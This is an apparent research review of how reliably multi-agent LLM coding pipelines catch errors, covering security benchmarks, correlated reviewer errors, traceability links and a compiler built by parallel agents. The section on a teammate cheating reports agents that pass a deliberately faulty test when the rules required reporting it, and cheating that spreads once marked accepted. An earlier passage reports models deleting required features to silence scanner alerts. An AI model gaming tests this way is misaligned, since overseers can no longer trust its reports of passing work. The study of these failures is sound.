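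Static analysers are a less reliable guide, although Bai and colleagues recommend supporting reviewer agents with such tools. Lunghi and colleagues interrupted a model whenever Semgrep raised an alert, removed the offending lines and told the model what was wrong. On the tasks best suited to analysers, this raised the share of DeepSeek-V4.1-flash's programs that were correct and secure from 52.5% to 64.4%. Simply telling the model to criticise and revise the code, with no analyser, raised it to 63.5%. The share of programs that worked and triggered no alerts rose from 10.0% to 57.1% with the Semgrep method, so judging the method by its own scanner would overstate the improvement about fourfold.

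On BaxBench, the alerts did harm. Semgrep flags a network setting that the tasks require, and the three models removed it in 79 of 83 cases, although they were instructed to put the task first. The share of DeepSeek's programs that were both correct and secure fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. When a log shows no scanner findings, the agent may therefore have removed a feature to clear an alert.

### Strong agents in late 2026

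GPT-4o-mini was a small and dated model by the time the Tampere study appeared, but much stronger agents still leave many known vulnerabilities in place. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on 450 tasks in seven languages. Each task removes code from a project with a known vulnerability and asks the agent to rewrite it from a description that never mentions security. The agents met the functional requirements in 74% to 91% of tasks. The best, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both correct and secure in 25.1% of tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24.7%.

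The researchers favoured difficult cases and every task contains a trap, so these percentages don't mean that three quarters of ordinary programs are insecure. But another benchmark, SusVibes, shows a similar gap. Zhao reports that the agent with the most correct programs produced correct ones 57% of the time, but ones that were both correct and secure only 11.8% of the time.

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the agent Kimi K3 had to write code that imports archives of data files. It compiled the project, wrote 33 checks of its own, and fixed a bug they exposed. The finished code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests, because the standard file reader Kimi K3 chose lets an uploaded file create objects inside the program. More checks like its own would not have revealed the problem. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the safe version of the same reader.

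Strong agents still copy insecure code, which was the most common fault in the Tampere study. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, asked five agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to fill gaps in real C and C++ projects. They kept each task the same but varied whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. When it was insecure, the share of secure answers fell by an average of 35.4 percentage points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

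When the researchers asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code for bugs, the agents identified the weakness in 69.9% of cases. The model could therefore have noticed many of these failures, which is a good argument for a separate security review, even by the same model. But the researchers asked only about code they knew to be vulnerable, so the figure doesn't show how many false alarms such a review would raise.

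A reviewer running on a different model might catch more. At least one of Wu and colleagues' six agents wrote a correct and secure solution for 198 of the 450 tasks, compared with 113 for the best single agent. But a pipeline could benefit from this only if it could identify which of several working programs was secure, and the researchers didn't test whether a second model could do that.

The simplest improvement was to add one sentence to each task asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 24.7% to 46.2% and hardly affected whether its programs worked. It helped most with technical faults, such as unsafe handling of files or memory. It did little for programs that revealed data they should have withheld, because those tasks didn't state who was allowed to see what.

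## Faulty agents: whether the others correct a mistake

The easiest way to measure how often agents correct one another is to introduce mistakes deliberately. In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made one agent in a team faulty without telling the others and measured how much the team's results worsened.

The researchers made an agent faulty in two ways. Sometimes they rewrote its instructions so that it did its usual job but introduced errors that were hard to spot. At other times the agent worked normally, but a program replaced some lines of its messages with wrong ones before the other agents read them. By default, the program replaced a fifth of the lines in every message.

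The experiments tested six teams of agents, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The tasks were HumanEval's 164 programming problems, 50 arithmetic questions with hidden traps, 100 sentences to translate, and 80 comparisons of two chatbots' answers, all scored from 0 to 100. Two of the teams did only the programming.

### Chains, flat teams and hierarchies

In a chain such as MetaGPT, each agent hands its work to the next. In a flat team, the agents talk to one another as equals. In a hierarchy, some agents discuss the problem and one above them decides. For example, two agents may debate an answer while a third acts as judge.

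Without a faulty agent, all three structures averaged between 60 and 62 points. With one, chains lost an average of 23.7 points, flat teams 10.5 and hierarchies 5.5. Huang and colleagues explain that the agent at the top of a hierarchy sees several answers to the same question, so it can pick a sound one. MetaGPT has only one engineer, so there is no other version to choose if its code is wrong. If this explanation is right, having several answers matters more than having a hierarchy, and a chain with two engineers might do as well as a hierarchy, but the experiment didn't test this.

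The programming results are less tidy. These are the scores with GPT-3.5 when the program altered every message from the faulty agent:

| Team | Structure | No fault | Wrong logic | Broken syntax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | Chain | 50.0 | 26.8 | 29.3 |
| Self-Collaboration | Chain | 76.2 | 40.9 | 75.6 |
| Camel | Flat | 62.2 | 29.3 | 42.7 |
| SPP | Flat | 65.2 | 34.8 | 28.7 |
| Multi-Agent Debate | Hierarchy | 62.2 | 53.7 | 67.1 |
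| AgentVerse | Hierarchy | 72.6 | 49.4 | 43.3 |

When the planted errors were in the logic, AgentVerse lost 23.2 points, the same as MetaGPT. The chains also lost slightly less on average than the flat teams. Most of the hierarchies' advantage in programming therefore comes from one debating team. With only two teams per structure, it's hard to separate the effect of the structure from the teams' other differences.

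In the Self-Collaboration row, broken syntax barely lowered the team's score because the team runs its code through a compiler. Errors that a compiler doesn't detect, such as a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0, lowered the score by nearly half.

The other agents repaired some of the damage. A single GPT-3.5 agent's programming score fell from 58.4 to 15.2 when the program altered its answers in the same way, while the six teams' average fell from 64.7 to 39.2. Rare faults did little harm. When only a fifth of the engineer's messages contained errors, MetaGPT scored 52.4, slightly above its normal result.

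A planted error could help. In one run, the error was so obvious that a second agent asked for a correction, and the first agent fixed an older bug at the same time.

### Two remedies, and what they didn't repair

Huang and colleagues tried two remedies. One adds a line to every agent's instructions that lets it challenge the work it receives. The other adds an inspector, an extra agent that reads and corrects every message.

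They tested both methods on Self-Collaboration, where faulty instructions had cut the programming score from 76.2 to 43.3. The score rose to 70.7 when agents could challenge one another, to 74.4 with the inspector, and to 75.0 with both, which recovered 96.4% of the loss. When messages were altered instead, using both methods recovered 93% of the loss.

However, the agents corrected almost none of the model's own mistakes, though they repaired nearly all the planted damage. When nobody had planted a fault, the remedies raised the score only from 76.2 to 76.8. That is one more problem solved out of 164, and the team had been failing 39.

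This makes sense because a planted error usually replaces something the model can do correctly, so another copy of the model can fix it. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that checkers should be tested on the generating model's own errors, because a checker can be excellent on random errors and still miss the ones that model tends to make. The 96.4% figure is therefore a reasonable guide to how well agents recover from slips, such as a garbled handover, but a poor guide to how well they notice a misunderstanding they share.

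Information from outside the team may help more. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, identified the agent whose work had deteriorated most and gave it retrieved evidence. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points, and token use rose by 16%. However, their tasks were factual and reasoning questions, where looking things up has an obvious benefit.

Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025) found that when someone deliberately compromises an agent, adding review and testing reduces the harm but does not eliminate it (*Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*).

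### Three checks can be worth little more than one

Suppose a program goes through three checks, each of which misses 20% of errors. If the misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%, of errors get through all three. If all three checks miss the same errors, 20% get through, and the second and third checks add nothing. When the checks are done by agents that run on one model and read the same faulty document, the share that gets through is somewhere between these two figures.

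Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, use a standard engineering formula for such cases. It splits each check's misses into a part with a cause that all the checks share and a part that is its own. If *m* is the miss rate and *s* the share of misses with a common cause, then:

*c* = *s* × *m*

*i* = (*m* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Here *c* is the chance that the common cause defeats every check at once, and *i* is each check's chance of missing the error otherwise. Tunctürk and colleagues apply this to agents that vote. For three checks in a row, the share of errors that gets past all of them is *c* + (1 − *c*)*i*³. With a miss rate of 20%, that gives:

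| Share of misses with a common cause | Errors that pass all three checks |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 25% | 5.4% |
| 50% | 10.1% |
| 100% | 20% |

If a tenth of the misses have a common cause, more than three times as many errors get through as would if the misses were independent. Even a hundred such checks couldn't bring the share of errors that get through below 2%.

Tunctürk and colleagues point out that copies of the last agent can't compensate for an error in a document they all receive from an earlier stage, such as a Gomoku design that says "five in a row" instead of "exactly five".

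Faulty code can mislead a tester in the same way. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), models wrote tests for programs with known faults. The tests found 25% of the faults when the model wrote them without any code, but only about 14% when it wrote them after the faulty code. MetaGPT's QA engineer also writes tests after the code. The selected faults were hard to expose, so both figures would probably be higher for ordinary faults.

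### How often models make or miss the same errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured how much reviewers overlap in the errors they find, using 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. When the same model reviewed a piece twice in separate sessions, 52.2% of the errors that either review found were found by both. For two different models, the overlap was 37% to 46%.

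In Song's study, two reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one of its reviews plus one by a different model found 56.7%. Some of that gain may come from a better second reviewer, since the mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model. The errors were planted, and two copies of a model probably miss more of the same errors when the errors are ones the model itself tends to make.

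Studies of complete programs avoid that problem because the models made the errors themselves. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 people had separately written the same missile-interception program. This time AI agents from several companies wrote it. Forty-eight versions passed the entry test, and each then ran on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 that independent failures would produce.

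Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The program had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many versions computed the circle that passes through all three points, but when the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them.

Majority voting reduced failures overall but did not correct this mistake. Across all possible groups of three versions, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. Most of the drop came from outvoting a single version that had failed 10,469 times. The groups that still failed did so on an average of about 416 inputs and never more than 419, which suggests that nearly all of them failed on the same inputs.

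*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result across twelve models and 224 problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and only 24% when the same model wrote all five.

It's less clear whether better models will make this worse. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. The errors of more accurate models were more alike. But in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), three newer models from different companies checked the work of coding agents, and their errors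 overlapped by only 20.6%. A team of different models could therefore catch many more mistakes than one model alone, although *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that many of the security flaws that reviewer agents approve recur across models.

Independent reviewers also reject more good work. If three independent reviewers each wrongly reject 10% of sound programs, and all three must approve, together they will reject 27% of sound programs (1 − 0.9³). *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a study of reviewers for hardware designs, found that they rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct code. It recommends combining different models, or settling their disagreements by simulation, rather than asking one model again.

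### When a teammate gets away with cheating

Agents can also fail together because they copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, whose design and predictions were fixed in advance. The experiments involved about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round, and about 80% of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

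Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. Under the rules, agents could not write code to fit particular tests and had to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it got past the faulty test anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could open a file of their teammates' earlier code, in which an automatic check had marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

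Vaid suggests that the "accepted" label works as permission, and that the cheat also shows agents a method that passes. Both seem to matter. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut cheating from 96%, but only to 68%. A teammate's warning worked much better before the cheat was accepted than after. With a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted.

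Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This result may not hold in other settings. Vaid notes that an earlier version, Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in experiments reported in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026). Hu and colleagues also found that cheats can survive when a system picks among several candidate solutions.

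In one of Vaid's experiments, a reviewer running on the same model as the workers approved only one of 172 cheats. A model can therefore recognise a violation by other copies of itself, although this is easier than noticing a mistake it doesn't know is a mistake. But 59 of the 172 workers that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too, even though the reviewer had rejected it in nearly every case. Rejecting a bad solution is therefore not enough if later agents can still read it.

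Vaid didn't test whether reviewers become more lenient after seeing accepted cheats. Until somebody does, it seems safer to show a reviewer the requirements and the code without the team's earlier verdicts. Vaid advises marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

The percentages don't apply directly to ChatDev or MetaGPT. Vaid's agents all worked on the same problem and could read one another's solutions, whereas a fixed pipeline usually has one programmer, with no other solutions to copy. That programmer may still be given a faulty test if the agent that wrote it misread the rules, and code that passes the test will then look finished.

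Handovers may limit how far the habit of cheating spreads. Within the same conversation, agents cheated on a new problem 70% of the time after seeing a cheat accepted, compared with 32% when they started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A pipeline that passes on documents should therefore carry over less of the habit than one long conversation would. Versions of ChatDev that reuse shortcuts from earlier tasks are more at risk of this, because an accepted cheat could become one of the shortcuts.

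## Pipelines that link each requirement to code and tests

A requirement that nobody implemented should be easier to spot than a misunderstanding the agents share, which they are unlikely to notice by rereading one another's work. A pipeline can help by recording traceability links, which connect each requirement to the part of the design, code or tests that implements or checks it. In the Gomoku game, "a line of exactly five stones wins" might link to `check_winner` in the design, to the finished function, and to a test that places six stones in a row. If the link to a test is missing, a short script can report the gap without any code specific to Gomoku.

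Such links would have been useful for MetaGPT, whose code often departed from its own design in E2EDev's tests. But a link doesn't show that the code is right. If the architect agent shortens the rule to "five in a row", a link from the requirement to that sentence is still accurate, because the sentence deals with the requirement, but the game is wrong.

### RADIANT: following one requirement through six phases

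*Model-Driven Discipline for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes RADIANT, which has one of the most thorough systems of links. RADIANT turns a list of requirements into design models, which are structured descriptions that ordinary software can read and check, but it does not produce a finished application. The main example is an underwater robot with a safety controller that takes over near obstacles. Under one requirement, the controller may switch from "operator control" to its "main operating mode" only if, among other conditions, the robot is almost stationary and more than 300 mm from any fixed obstacle.

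1. A person writes the requirement. This is the only manual phase. Wei and colleagues advise keeping each requirement to a single point, capitalising general concepts and putting particular instances in quotation marks.
2. Agents extract the concepts and instances. Here they might list "Mode" as a concept and the two modes as instances of it.
3. Agents write a small modelling language for the project, which defines what a description of this robot can contain. Engineers who already have a suitable language can skip this phase.
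4. Agents write a program that builds a model of the robot in that language.
5. Agents write a state machine, a diagram of the controller's modes and the permitted switches between them. The requirement becomes an arrow from one mode to the other. A conventional program called FDR checks that the controller can't get stuck or loop forever without responding. If it can, a repair agent receives the sequence of events that caused the problem.
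6. The engineer continues with ordinary modelling tools. If somebody changes 300 mm to 500 mm, software notices that the requirement no longer matches the fingerprint stored with its links, and follows them to everything the change affects.

In phases 2 to 5, one agent produces the artefact, another checks it, and a third writes the links. Conventional software then tests the result, for example by trying to parse the language or run the program.

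To make the state machine checkable, RADIANT replaces numerical conditions with true-or-false variables. FDR therefore can't check whether the limit is 300 mm or 3 mm, and engineers have to put the numbers back afterwards.

### How good RADIANT's links were

Wei and colleagues wrote the correct models and links by hand, without a language model, and compared RADIANT's output with them over ten runs on each of three models. Their main measure, F1, combines precision (the share of reported items that are right) with recall (the share of right items that the system reports):

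F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Links from requirements to arrows in the state machine scored a perfect 1.00 with all three LLMs, while links from requirements to concepts scored 0.53 to 0.72. For the modelling language and the robot model, the researchers checked whether links existed and led to something, but not whether the target was correct. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 27% of the state-machine links pointed to something that wasn't in the generated model.

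The test of phase 6 also gave perfect scores. The researchers changed each of 18 requirements in every run, and the software always identified exactly the affected arrow. The test was easy because each requirement described a single arrow. A change to a requirement that affects many parts of a system is harder to trace, and more likely to cause trouble if a link is missing.

RADIANT's agents were compared with a single call to the same model in each phase:

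| Model | Valid modelling language, one call | Valid language, several agents | Working robot model, one call | Working robot model, several agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 50% | 100% | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Qwen3-max | 0% | 80% | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Groups of agents were much better than single calls at producing files that the tools would accept. They weren't consistently better at getting the content right, and with Sonnet their modelling-language output was slightly less accurate. The gain in accepted files may come more from the checking software than from the division of roles. All of Qwen's single calls failed because they left out a required line at the top of the file, which a single agent could probably have added after seeing the error message.

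Six engineers also built the robot's models by hand and with RADIANT. The work took 278 to 510 minutes by hand and 20 to 42 minutes with RADIANT, not counting one conversion step or the writing of the requirements, which the engineers received ready-made.

### TraceDev: looking for missing links

*TraceDev* applies the idea to ordinary Java programs. Its input is a use case, a structured description of one task that lists the user, the starting conditions, the steps and the outcome. The paper illustrates why links matter with a program that ChatDev wrote for editing a cultural site's details in a tourism system. The program followed the main steps but omitted the starting condition that the agency had logged in.

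TraceDev has five agents. A refiner rewrites vague steps, changing "Check that…" to "The system checks that…", for example. A designer draws diagrams of the program's parts and their interactions, a developer writes the code, a tester tests it, and a validator maintains the links. For each requirement, the validator asks a language model which part of the design deals with it. A parser, which reads code by fixed rules, then looks for that part in the code. If a link is missing, the designer or developer has up to three rounds to repair it.

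These are the shares of tests passed on two sets of use cases, eTour (tourism) and SMOS (education):

| Use cases and model | TraceDev | ChatDev | MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| eTour, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.6% | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| SMOS, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.8% | 24.7% | 12.9% |
| eTour, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 16.5% | 20.0% |
| SMOS, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 44.8% | 16.8% | 16.0% |

A language model wrote the tests from the use cases and the original programs, and the researchers kept those that the original programs passed. TraceDev's developers ran the comparison themselves, but a lead this large and consistent is probably real for this kind of task. TraceDev didn't need many more tokens than its two competitors, and with DeepSeek it used fewer than either.

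The links explain only part of the lead. Without the validator, a model judged that the code included the function being tested in 39.9% of test cases, down from 54.8%, so the links seem to help agents notice omissions. Without the tester, the share of tests passed fell from 47.2% to 13.9%.

The researchers didn't measure how many of TraceDev's links were correct. They acknowledge that a wrong link may cause unnecessary changes, but it could also hide an omission, which would be worse. The validator looks for requirements without links, so it would treat a requirement with a false link as finished. The parser only looks for a matching definition or call, so an empty function called `check_winner` would pass. TraceDev's links don't include its tests, so an auditor can't use them to find untested requirements.

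### Writing the tests before the code

*Compiling Large Multi-modal Requirement Documents into Runnable Software Systems* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents ARC, which links requirements to tests as well as code. ARC starts from a document of text and screenshots, organised as a network of features. Each feature has scenarios in the given-when-then format that E2EDev also uses.

ARC works down through the features. For each one, it designs the screens, server functions and database tables, and writes tests for them before any code exists. It then works back up, writing the code for the smallest features first and running it against those tests. A record links every requirement to its design, tests and code. If the code still fails after the allotted attempts, ARC keeps the last version and moves on, so a link to a test doesn't necessarily mean the test passed.

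Kong and colleagues had ARC and four competitors imitate parts of six well-known websites. People wrote between 30 and 80 tests per site, based on how the real site behaves, and the tests operated the finished copies through their graphical interfaces. All five systems used Gemini 3 Pro, and the figures are averages over three runs:

| Website | ARC | MetaGPT | OpenHands | Cursor | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
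| BookStack (wiki) | 91.1% | 76.7% | 55.6% | 54.4% | 52.2% |
| Keep (notes) | 91.9% | 55.6% | 40.0% | 40.7% | 69.6% |
| Stack Overflow (questions) | 86.7% | 53.3% | 37.2% | 35.0% | 36.1% |
| PrestaShop (shop) | 85.8% | 48.0% | 20.4% | 68.0% | 34.7% |
| 12306 (train tickets) | 78.8% | 41.3% | 31.7% | 50.8% | 45.0% |
| Ctrip (travel) | 75.4% | 18.8% | 15.0% | 36.3% | 23.8% |

ARC's average lead over the best competitor on each site is about 26 percentage points. The paper's headline figure of 50.6% is the relative improvement. MetaGPT had the highest average of the four competitors, even though it met almost no requirements on E2EDev. This is further evidence that its near-zero score on E2EDev had a lot to do with the set-up.

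ARC took two to six hours per site and used 12 to 27 million tokens, while MetaGPT took less than an hour and used at most 1.3 million. The competing systems could have used more but stopped early. Some of ARC's advantage may therefore come from persistence, as a single agent's gains did when Lyu and colleagues told it to check more before finishing.

Removing parts of ARC gives the best available evidence on whether the links themselves improve the code:

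| Version | Average share of tests passed |
|---|---|
| Full ARC | 85% |
| Without the record of links | 81% |
| Without tests written first | 55% |
| Without the feature-by-feature order | 50% |

The tests and the order of work matter far more than the links. On the train-ticket site, removing the links lowered the score by 1.25 points, or one test in 80, while the full system's results varied by several points between runs. The links may still help people maintain the software later, but this experiment doesn't measure that.

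In a separate study, 21 students in seven groups used ARC to copy the train-ticket site. The groups spent an average of 5.6 hours each, and their sites passed 90% of the tests. Participants said the links helped them understand the generated system. However, one group found it hard to work out which requirement, test or step had caused a fault, which the links should have made easy.

Tests written from a document also miss whatever the document leaves out. The researchers' own document for the train-ticket site didn't say that two users can't register the same ID, so ARC's copy failed the tests that checked for this. On a benchmark of 101 Android apps, filling in missing details in the requirements raised ARC's score from 42% to 68%. Writing the six documents for the websites took about 1,200 hours of work. These documents concentrate on features, and Kong and colleagues acknowledge that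 ARC may overlook security.

### When a model writes the link

To create a link, a model has to judge whether an English sentence and a piece of code or design concern the same thing. *Rethinking Requirement-to-Code Traceability Through Single-Agent and Multi-Agent Approaches* (Banerjee, Abualhaija and colleagues, 2026) tested how well GPT-5 does this for existing programs. It used three Java projects that come with lists of correct links: the eTour tourism system, a medical records system and a drone controller. Only 1% to 5% of the possible requirement-file pairs are real links.

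A single agent read each requirement and all the code. In one multi-agent version, a critic looked for wrong links and another agent revised the list of links. In the other, one agent argued for linking files, a second argued against, and a judge decided. The cautious prompt asked for links, while the inclusive one told the model to prefer wrong links to missed ones.

| Approach | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F2 |
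|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for similar files, then judge each one | Cautious | 43.6% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Single agent | Cautious | 43.5% | 50.4% | 46.8% |
| Single agent | Inclusive | 17.8% | 80.9% | 46.3% |
| Critic and reviser | Inclusive | 26.9% | 66.5% | 49.4% |
| Debate | Cautious | 35.8% | 60.2% | 50.8% |
| Debate | Inclusive | 24.5% | 71.0% | 49.5% |

F2 resembles F1 but gives more weight to recall, because a missing link is harder for a person to discover than a wrong one:

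F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

Debate improved this score by three or four points over a single agent with the same prompt, a modest gain for several extra calls to the model. No approach was accurate enough to use without checking. With the inclusive prompt, about three quarters of the links from the debate were wrong, and it still missed 29% of the real ones. It does save work, since a person checking the results for eTour would have to review 797 suggested links instead of all 6,728 possible pairs.

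One requirement in the medical system shows why the task is hard. A doctor must be able to view a lab procedure with the patient's and technician's names. The procedure's record contains only ID numbers, so the program gets the names from other files, including one described as handling authentication. The cautious single agent found one of the six relevant files. The debate found three, including the authentication file, because its agents reconsidered files they had first rejected. With the inclusive prompt, it found four but added twelve irrelevant ones.

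Misleading comments also cause errors. According to a comment in eTour, badly translated from Italian, a function returns an empty result when it finds a match, which is the opposite of what it does. An agent that relies on the comment may link the wrong file. Agents write many of the comments in generated code, so a programmer agent's mistaken comment could lead the linking agent to make the same kind of error.

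Linking is easier for a pipeline that records links while it writes the code, because the requirement it is implementing is already identified. The percentages therefore aren't estimates for TraceDev or ARC. But RADIANT also recorded links as it worked, and its links from requirements to concepts were still far from perfect.

### Can a confidence score identify the bad links?

If a model also scores how likely each link is to be correct, people could check only the low-scoring links. This works best if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of links scored 0.8 are correct.

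Essam, Wael and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Trust-Aware Multi-Agent Traceability* on 535 requirements, component descriptions and test descriptions for car systems. Their system first finds similar texts, then uses a model to judge whether they should be linked and score the link from 0 to 1. It had a precision of 0.90 and a recall of 0.69. Links from requirements to tests were the least accurate, with an F1 of 0.71, compared with 0.83 for links from requirements to components.

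The paper calls its scores calibrated but doesn't report the calibration error. Its results at different cut-offs allow a rough estimate. For every 100 real links, a cut-off of 0.7 gives about 105 suggested links, 82 of them right. A cut-off of 0.8 gives about 70, with 65 right. About 34 links therefore scored between 0.7 and 0.8, and 17 of those, or 49%, were right. The same calculation for the other ranges gives:

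| Model's score | Links that were right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 2% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 16% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 49% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 87% |
| 0.9 and above | 98% |

These figures are approximate because the published results are averages over five car systems. Still, high scores were reliable, and links scored 0.55 were almost always wrong. The model's instructions defined 0.50 to 0.69 as "partial implementation", so the score is closer to a grade than a probability. A team using such scores should check a sample of links by hand before choosing a cut-off.

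Essam and colleagues also show how bad links can make a project look finished. With all their controls turned off, the average system had 169 links, and 100% of its traceability paths counted as complete. With the controls on, it had 64 links, and 34% of its paths counted as complete.

### Approval by a person

Software companies also offer a simpler safeguard, in which a person approves the documents before the agent writes code. With GitHub's open-source Spec Kit, released in September 2025, the user typically approves a specification, a technical plan and a list of tasks in turn. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) describes the user's main role as steering, while the agent does most of the writing.

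Amazon's Kiro works similarly, with separate files for requirements, design and tasks, according to its *Concepts* page. Its requirements follow a fixed pattern, such as "WHEN a user submits invalid email format THE SYSTEM SHALL display email validation error". This pattern makes each requirement fairly easy to turn into a test. Users can comment on particular passages, and Kiro can search the requirements for gaps and contradictions.

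Approval can be very quick, though, or skipped. A Kiro guide tells users that after reading the design they can type "LGTM" (looks good to me) to move on, and Kiro describes its "Quick Spec" mode as working "without approval gates".

No experiment seems to have planted errors in such documents and counted how many of the errors people caught before approving them. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* describes a four-month pilot of Spec Kit with 14 experienced engineers in three teams, but the pilot was explicitly not a controlled experiment. RADIANT's six engineers reviewed generated designs, but the reported accuracy is the pipeline's, so it doesn't show whether the engineers caught any mistakes.

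The closest evidence comes from the preparation of E2EDev, where people revised about a fifth of the requirements that a model had drafted. This suggests that careful readers can find a lot to correct. However, unlike someone waiting for an agent to start coding, these readers had a working program to compare the drafts with and were there to correct them.

Public code doesn't settle the question either. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) counted 780,335 recorded changes to specification files. In 81.2% of cases, the same pull request (a set of changes submitted together for approval) also changed code. A colleague reviewing the pull request would often see the specification only after the code existed, though the developer may have approved it earlier.

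Even a carefully checked document helps only if the agent follows it and somebody keeps it up to date. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026), which presents a competing tool, reports that Spec Kit generates a lot of text and that agents using it often ignore detailed instructions. It also says that Kiro's specifications are deleted once a feature is released. A later auditor would then have the code but not the approved requirements.

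## Checks from outside the pipeline: a reference compiler and machine-checked proofs

An auditor who has a program's code but not its requirements can still check the program if another one already does the same job. C compilers, which translate C programs into instructions a processor can run, are a useful example because good ones have existed for decades. In February 2026, Anthropic published an account of a team of agents that wrote a new C compiler, with tests and a reference compiler from outside the team.

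### Sixteen agents without a company

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 without internet access. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they wrote a C compiler in 100,000 lines of Rust, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux 6.9 for three kinds of processor and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

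Each agent in the team picked a task and put a small text file naming it in a shared folder, so that the others would leave it alone. The agent then changed its own copy of the code, merged the result with the others' work and deleted the file, and a new session started on another task. No agent directed the others, and the team had no product manager, architect or fixed order of work. Carlini did give a few agents standing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation.

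Carlini spent most of the effort on tests, collecting existing suites, writing scripts that built well-known open-source programs, and adding tests whenever the agents made a new kind of mistake. Carlini writes that the check must be nearly perfect, "otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem". Late in the project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini also put the agents' changes through automatic tests.

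### GCC as the reference

While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, was harder to divide among them because it is one huge program. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes.

Carlini got around this with GCC, an established free compiler. A script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault wasn't in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it didn't, the script could narrow the search by recompiling some of those files with GCC and testing again. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files at the same time. Some pairs of files failed only when the new compiler had compiled both, and finding them took a further search.

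GCC's behaviour didn't depend on how the agents interpreted C. If all 16 had misinterpreted the same rule, a kernel that relied on that rule would still have crashed. Tests written by a pipeline's own engineer agent, as in MetaGPT, could have contained the same mistake.

The compiler still had obvious gaps. The code for one early stage of starting an x86 computer must fit into 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's version took up more than 60, so it called GCC for that stage. Its own assembler and linker, which produce the final runnable file, were still buggy. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but his fixes often broke something else. Willison's *The Claude C Compiler* quotes a more favourable review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who compared the code to "a competent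 textbook implementation".

### What the test suites missed

The agents had spent two weeks working to pass their test suites, so a 99% pass rate was weak evidence of how the compiler would handle other programs. Csmith and YARPGen, which generate random C programs, soon provided better evidence. YARPGen computes in advance what each program should print. Csmith can't do this, so its users compile each program with two compilers and compare the results, which is called differential testing.

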